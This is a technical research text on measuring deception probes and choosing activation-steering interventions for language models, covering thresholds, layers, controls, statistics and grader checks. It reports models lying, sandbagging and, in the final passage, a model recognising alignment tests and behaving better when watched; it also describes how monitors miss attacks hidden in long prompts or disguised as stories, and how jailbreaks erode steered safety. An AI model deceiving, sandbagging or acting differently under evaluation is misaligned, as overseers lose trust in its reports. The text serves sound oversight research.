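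A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of honest replies, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of only 50%, and 0.99 to 83%. Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ in how many lies they catch. Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset that flagged 1% of its honest answers. Their persona direction then caught 47% of the lies, while a combined detector with a slightly higher average AUROC (0.906 against 0.899) caught 38%.

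In practice, a detector can't have a separate threshold for every kind of lie. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.936 on denials of hazardous knowledge, but when they set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. The probe scored most of these lies higher than honest answers in the same dataset, but all of them lower than the top 1% of ordinary answers.

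### Choosing settings on several kinds of data

Scores on a random split may not help in choosing a layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, the cross-validated AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. On other data, the choice of layer can make a large difference. With the same training recipe, Al Zami and colleagues' probe scored 0.109 on the denials of knowledge at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

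The best layer also depends on the kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared two layers of a Mistral model, 20% and 66% of the way up. The later layer raised a logistic probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something false, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. Choosing the layer on the first dataset would therefore have produced a detector that usually ranks lies below honest answers on the second.

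A better procedure is to leave out one dataset at a time, train on the others, and choose the setting with the best average score on the datasets left out. This is also a better way to choose the strength of regularization, the penalty on large probe weights. A weak penalty lets a probe use many small regularities in its training data, and most of these also hold in test examples split at random from the same data. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the penalty on examples from three deception datasets that the probe had not trained on.

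This kind of selection has brought only modest gains so far. Natarajan and colleagues used the same three datasets to choose the best all-purpose probe from many trained with different instructions. It averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets, versus 0.689 for the standard probe. Ying and colleagues chose their layer and probe type by how well probes transferred between the five kinds of truth, but the resulting single-domain probes still failed on sycophantic lies.

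The training data may deserve more attention than the layer. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained only 2.7%. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) used a language model to generate training examples for other detectors, such as one for harmful content. Changing only the generation prompt shifted AUROC by 0.01 to 0.23, depending on the test data.

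More variety does not always help, however. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice on any of their four test sets.

The most practical example of choosing a threshold comes from Google DeepMind and concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used different kinds of data for training, for validation and for testing. They set the threshold on the validation data to minimize

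Σ w_i · error_i / Σ w_i

where each error is a false-positive rate or a miss rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights reflect how rare attacks are, which AUROC ignores.

Kramár and colleagues had no very long prompts in their validation data, so validation could not show how a probe would perform on them. In the test, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks hidden in long prompts. An attack of 100 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Taking the highest score over any stretch of ten tokens cut the misses on long prompts to 3.03%, but this probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

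### Probes for known kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue that organizations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each, rather than rely on a universal lie detector. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and hoaxes. When they picked the best of these probes for each dataset, the average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe.

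They made that choice after seeing the results, which inflates the score. A fairer test used new examples of each type, written by a language model. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types and was among the best three probes for 8 of them, compared with the 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore seems to help.

The gains may be too small for some uses. The best targeted probe raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 for lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, and from 0.518 to 0.657 for sandbagging. These scores are no better than those that accompanied detection rates below 8% in Bajwa and Poesio's study. A developer also has to know the relevant types of deception beforehand, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new ones.

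Running several targeted probes together would cover more types of lies but also raise more false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag only about 0.06%, so each would catch fewer lies. Probes that make similar mistakes would add fewer false alarms, but they would probably also add less coverage.

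A second check that uses more compute can remove some of these false alarms. Kramár and colleagues sent the requests on which their probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the error bars were wide. The second check would not catch a deceptive reply that the probe confidently scored as honest, because only uncertain cases reach it.

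## Procedures for selecting an intervention

Google DeepMind's detector for cyberattack requests ran a cheap probe on every request and a language model only on the uncertain ones. A search for an intervention can divide the work in a similar way, using a proxy metric to discard most candidates and written answers to choose among the rest. A careful version has six steps:

1. Define the target behavior and the side effects that would rule a candidate out.
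2. Build the directions on one set of prompts.
3. Score every candidate with a proxy and keep a shortlist.
4. Have the model write answers with each shortlisted candidate on a second set of prompts, grade them, and choose a winner.
5. Freeze the winner, including its layer and strength.
6. Compare steered and unsteered answers on a third set of prompts, once, and report the result.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

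Researchers who define success after seeing the results can usually find a test that their preferred candidate passes. Side effects need the most thought, because the usual checks miss some of them. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) distinguishes three kinds of side effect: damage to general abilities, damage to related behavior that should stay the same, and damage to that related behavior under unusual prompts.

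One example is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests that merely look harmful. One method first removes from the steering direction whatever it shares with the direction for refusing truly harmful requests. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this method raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 93%. Scores for general knowledge and math changed by at most 2 points, and a safety score on harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. But when the harmful requests were preceded by a jailbreak, a text written to get around safety training, the safety score fell from 0.55 to 0.30. All five methods tested lowered the safety score on jailbroken requests in all four models.

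This step should also include limits on capability loss. Raj applied his limits to each of three benchmarks separately, and the benchmark that came closest to the limit differed between models. It was often the academic benchmark for Llama 3.1 and the plausible-continuation benchmark for the other three models, so limiting losses on only one benchmark would have protected some models better than others. At least one test should require written answers, since Raj's multiple-choice limits did not prevent losses in written math.

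### Why the prompts need three separate sets

A direction can pick up details of the prompts it was derived from, so its score on those prompts may be too high. Comparing candidates on the second set avoids this and also reveals mismatches between the proxy and the behavior, because the model now has to generate text. The winner's score on the second set is still too high, because it was picked partly by chance. For 15 equally good candidates whose scores vary independently, the overstatement on 100 prompts is about 8 points, so the published figure has to come from the third set.

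For free text, Hundia and colleagues used 128 pairs of answers to build vectors, 32 to choose among them and 32 for testing. Computing d′ requires only the first group, so making the shortlist used none of the data set aside for choosing and testing.

Freezing the choice matters most when the final test goes badly. Raj's rule was never to choose again after a failure. A researcher who picks the runner-up at that point has used the third set for selection and needs fresh prompts for the next test.

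Sometimes there is too little data to compute, tune and test an intervention on separate sets. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same 15 recorded attempts per task to compute and tune an intervention for steering robots, and kept 30 attempts in unseen surroundings for the test. Sharing data this way may lead to a worse choice of intervention, but it doesn't inflate the reported result.

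### The budget

Take the earlier grid of 110 candidates and a shortlist of three layers at all five strengths.

| | Full search | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that need written answers | 110 | 15 |
| Answers for choosing, on 100 prompts | 11,000 | 1,500 |
| Answers for the final test, on 300 prompts with and without steering | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 11,600 | 2,100 |

The shortlist reduces the number of answers to generate by 82%, and the final test is still fairly precise. If the behavior appears in 50% of unsteered answers and 65% of steered ones, and steering changes whether it appears on 35% of the prompts, the 95% interval for the 15-point gain runs from about 8.5 to 21.5 points.

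A researcher could divide the 1,500 answers unevenly. Testing all 15 candidates on 40 prompts takes 600 answers, which leaves 900 to test the best six on 150 more prompts. Each of those six would then have 190 answers, instead of the 100 from an even split.

A search program can also choose each new candidate using the results of earlier trials. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses such a program, with a limit of 50 trials per concept. Its proxy is a form of directional agreement, measured just before the model starts to write. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result in the same run by 39.8% on average. Because each run is compared with its own best result, a restricted search could appear faster if its best result were worse, but its final results were mostly about as good as those of the unrestricted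 search.

Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether a steered answer will succeed, so a search over steering strengths needs far fewer full answers. The classifier is another proxy, and training it requires generating and grading full answers.

### Are graded answers too noisy?

A score from 100 graded answers may be noisy, while d′ or a logit difference over many questions can be very stable. We can compare these scores as ways to select an intervention using the bell-curve model applied earlier to the winner's curse. In that model, the share of the possible improvement that a selection captures equals the correlation between the score used and the true effect.

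Suppose the candidates' true success rates have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Scores from 100 graded answers then have a correlation of 0.74 with the true rates, compared with 0.51 for scores from 30 answers. Even a proxy with no noise would need a correlation above 0.74 with the behavior to be a better guide than 100 answers. In the three multimodal models described earlier, probe accuracy had correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 with steering success across layers. By this calculation, it is about as informative as 13 to 36 graded answers per candidate. Such a proxy is useful for making a shortlist because it takes almost no compute, but it is a poor replacement for grading written answers.

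### Validating a proxy before relying on it

A researcher can check whether a shortlist is safe to use by running the full search for a few behaviors and calculating how much of the best gain the shortlist would have recovered. For 15 behaviors, three full searches and 12 shortlisted ones take 60,000 answers, compared with 174,000 for 15 full searches. The three full searches also produce usable interventions.

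The same data show, without any further answers, whether the proxy beats a random shortlist or a fixed middle layer.

A reported percentage can be a share of the performance itself or only of the gain from steering, so it is important to check which. Miao and colleagues report that their selection rule reached 93% of the best performance while trying only 3% to 8% of the possible settings. This is a share of the performance itself, so if a robot succeeded 50% of the time without steering and 70% with the best setting, 93% of the best would be a 65% success rate, which recovers 75% of the gain.

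Some plausible proxies fail this kind of test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how strongly the steered answers showed the behavior. That distance, unlike d′, doesn't account for the spread within each class, which may be why d′ has done better.

A rule for choosing a layer that works on one model may not work on another. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, added steering vectors while fine-tuning models, always at the layer just past the middle. On three Qwen models, at least one of their two main variants improved accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. On a Llama model, the variant that had usually done better gained only 0.23 points on average. The choice of layer was the cause,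 at least on school math problems, where layers 10, 13 and 19 all beat ordinary fine-tuning but the default layer, 15, did not. Quarter-length training runs at each layer, scored on 500 examples held back from training, identified the best layer for both this model and a small Qwen model.

### Testing a few candidates the proxy rejected

After validation, a researcher who tests only the shortlist will miss any good candidate that the proxy ranked low. Also testing five random candidates from the other 95 takes 500 more answers. If 10% of the rejected candidates are better than the winner, five draws have only about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Across searches for ten behaviors, the chance of drawing at least one rises above 99%.

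A rejected candidate may also outperform the selected one by chance, so the researcher should compare the two on new prompts before concluding that the proxy has failed.

### Control directions

Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations changes its output, so a large change in behavior doesn't show that the chosen direction matters. Researchers therefore compare the chosen vector with control directions, commonly of three kinds.

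A random vector of the same length as the real one shows what adding a vector of that length does to the model. But two vectors of the same length can disturb a model very differently, so a stricter control scales each random vector until it disturbs the model on unrelated text as much as the real one does. A shuffled-label control reverses each pair of examples with probability one half before averaging the differences. This keeps the examples and the arithmetic the same but removes the consistent link to the behavior.

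Raj compared each of his 109 frozen interventions with 20 control directions of each kind. The gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls for 96% of interventions with equal-length controls, 84% with equal-disruption controls and 72% with shuffled-label controls.

Vectors built from shuffled labels are hard to outperform, partly because they are often nearly the same as the vector built from the real labels. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The vector changed a logit difference by 4.23. The paper compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds, all scaled to cause about the same disruption on neutral prompts.

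| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the vector | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

All four shuffled directions that beat the vector had a cosine of at least 0.80 with it. To see why, suppose every pair of examples differs along exactly the same line. Reversing some pairs and averaging then gives a vector on that line again, only shorter and perhaps pointing the other way, and rescaling restores its length. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is about

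A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where d_i is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of their average, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. More pairs do not make A smaller. In this case A was 0.61, and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. A vector built from very consistent pairs can therefore fail to beat its shuffled controls because the pairs are consistent. Computing the cosines takes no further runs of the model, so a researcher should report them with the result.

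The random directions also had a surprisingly large average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's. In Raj's experiments, the average for random directions was close to zero. The difference may arise from how he averaged the results. He pooled steering toward a behavior with steering against it, which would have canceled out a shift that any disturbance produces.

A vector can have a larger effect than random directions without it being clear what the vector controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects relative to random directions in four answer formats. The average effect was 4.94 standardized units in the original format and about 5 in two others, but zero when the answers were reversed. Comparing the vector with random directions only in the original format would have missed this difference.

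When choosing a vector against sycophancy, it also helps to test it on users who are right. Luo and colleagues steered a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model on 64 facts and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering made the model resist users who were wrong. In every case except Qwen with one of the scoring methods, it also made the model agree less with users who were right, which suggests that the vector may simply have made it contradict people. By these scores, Qwen looked like the better model to steer, but DeepSeek did better when people graded free text. DeepSeek's rate of correct answers to mistaken users rose by 17.2 points, with no loss when the user was right, while Qwen's rose by only 1.6 points.

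Testing twenty control directions in free text on 300 prompts would take 6,000 answers, nearly three times as many as the whole shortlisted search. A reasonable compromise is to run many controls with a logit measure and about five in free text, on the frozen candidate only.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If 110 interventions have no effect, about five or six will still appear significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, K. Holm's method is a little less strict. It tests the smallest p-value at 5%/K, the next at 5%/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not significant.

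The number of random control directions limits how small a p-value can be. If none of B controls beats the vector, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). Luo and colleagues started with 100 controls of each of three kinds and wanted significance at 1% after Holm's correction across the three. The smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, or about 3%, so no result could have been significant. They increased the number to 320 of each kind, which lowers the minimum to 0.9%. Raj's 20 controls cannot give a p-value below about 4.8%, and he treats his percentages as descriptive.

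Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals for experiments on model internals. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. With n randomly drawn prompts and a permitted error rate δ, the true average then lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one, whatever the distribution of scores. For K candidates, δ/K replaces δ.

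This interval holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every few prompts and stops when it looks good will be wrong more often than δ. An anytime-valid interval remains correct however often one looks. The simplest version replaces δ at the nth prompt with

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

These values add up to δ over all n, so the total risk of error stays within the limit. The table gives the distance from the measured average to either end of a 95% interval.

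| Prompts | One candidate, fixed n | 15 candidates, fixed n | 110 candidates, fixed n | One candidate, checked at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Correcting for 110 candidates instead of 15 widens the interval only slightly, while being able to stop at any time doubles its width. All these intervals are twice as wide for the difference between steered and unsteered scores, because a difference can range from −1 to 1.

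Asiaee also uses a tighter anytime-valid interval based on betting. For each possible average m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m. After scores B_1 to B_n, the gambler has

(1 + λ_1(B_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(B_n − m))

where each stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 95% interval, one therefore rules out every m for which the money reaches 20.

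In an experiment on GPT-2 small, Asiaee wanted to show that 13 attention heads restore at least 90% of a behavior. This took 102 samples with the betting interval and 1,875 with the simpler anytime-valid interval. The betting interval helps most when scores vary little, and here they varied very little around an average of 0.972. The reduction in samples would probably be much smaller for a behavior that appears in about half of the answers.

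A researcher who follows the six steps needs few of these corrections, because they make no claim about the winner's score on the second set and test only one frozen candidate on the third, with a fixed number of prompts. Corrections become necessary when a report gives results for several candidates, behaviors or side effects. The corrections also make it safe to stop early, for example to drop candidates that are clearly behind. However, no interval can fix a metric that doesn't match the question. Asiaee points out that the method certifies an estimate for a given metric but doesn't show that the metric captures what one wants to know.

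### Checking the judge

When a language model grades the answers, the final test also relies on a proxy. Researchers can check the model's grades by having people grade a sample of the same texts. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives a reasonable example to follow. Three people compared 200 steered outputs with unsteered ones and said which showed the intended reasoning strategy more clearly. The language model agreed with them 82% of the time, and between 75% and 85% depending on the strategy.

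The standard for a judge's agreement with people is how well people agree with each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.58 between human grades and those of the judge used in AxBench, while people's grades correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as good as one person, and a single grade from either is unreliable.

Averages over many answers are more dependable than verdicts on single answers. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges compared steered answers with unsteered ones 7,200 times, picking the better answer or calling a tie. They gave the same verdict only 59.2% of the time, but for three of four steering methods, both found that the study's proposed correction improved on ordinary steering.

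Two judges may also use the same scale differently. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, had two judges score 72 steering conditions. The judges' average scores were 0.22 and 0.40. Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.23 on the raw scores and 0.85 after rescaling each judge's scores to the same average and spread. A rule such as "accept any candidate that scores above 0.3" could therefore accept a candidate under one judge and reject it under the other, even if both rank the candidates similarly. It is safer to use one judge throughout and compare each candidate with the unsteered model.

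Two judges can agree and still be wrong, since both may make the same mistake on garbled text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives its judge a separate label for corrupted answers, so that they need not be labeled normal or successful. The judge's labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time.

Judging fluency may be harder than judging content. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), annotators agreed with the judge on 99% of 100 texts for sentiment and 97% for topic, but only 73% for fluency. They saw the judge's label and only marked whether they agreed, so these figures may be a little higher than if they had graded the texts without seeing it.

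A useless judge can also have high overall accuracy. If 90% of the texts are normal, a judge that calls everything normal is 90% accurate. Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring each label separately, counting both missed cases and false alarms, then averaging the scores. In this example it would be 0.47. Luo and colleagues required a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 before they would rely on their judge. The judge reached 0.562, so they based their main free-text results on human grades.

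The sample should contain both steered and unsteered answers, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of answers that show a behavior and wrongly flags 10% of those that do not. If steering raises the true rate from 30% to 50%, the measured rate rises from 34% to 50%, which somewhat understates a real gain. If steering instead leaves the true rate at 30% but makes the text odd enough that the judge wrongly flags 30% of the other answers, the measured rate still rises from 34% to 48%. Checking the judge only on unsteered answers would not distinguish these two cases.

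### Goodhart's law and the dispute over proxy tasks

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. This applies to scores for written answers as well as to metrics that take little compute. A team that uses the same prompts and judge for a year will gradually select interventions that suit those prompts and that judge.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team nevertheless argues that researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks, meaning concrete problems with a measurable result that stand in for a larger goal. Such a task is closer to the written-answer test than to a logit difference or d′. The team's main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it mostly judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, and in hindsight it learned little about their usefulness. It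 learned more from tasks such as building classifiers that still work on unfamiliar data. The autoencoders mostly did badly at these tasks, and the team gave the research a lower priority.

The team accepts that Goodhart's law applies to such tasks too. For instance, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to check regularly for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

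One critic, who otherwise supports the approach, calls this good advice but not a method, because it doesn't tell researchers how to notice, before they spend months on a task, that it no longer tracks the goal. Another objects to planning research around measurable benefits at all, since important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The team answers that researchers may explore freely for a limited time but should then show that their insights help with some task.

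The objection about curiosity matters little when selecting an intervention, because the researcher already knows which behavior should change. Noticing when a test has been overused is a more serious problem. New prompts, rejected candidates and human grades each provide a partial warning. If an intervention's gain is much larger on the old prompts than on new ones, the team has probably overused the old ones.

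Testing on new prompts doesn't help if all the tests share a flaw. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in a set of alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognizing tests, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.
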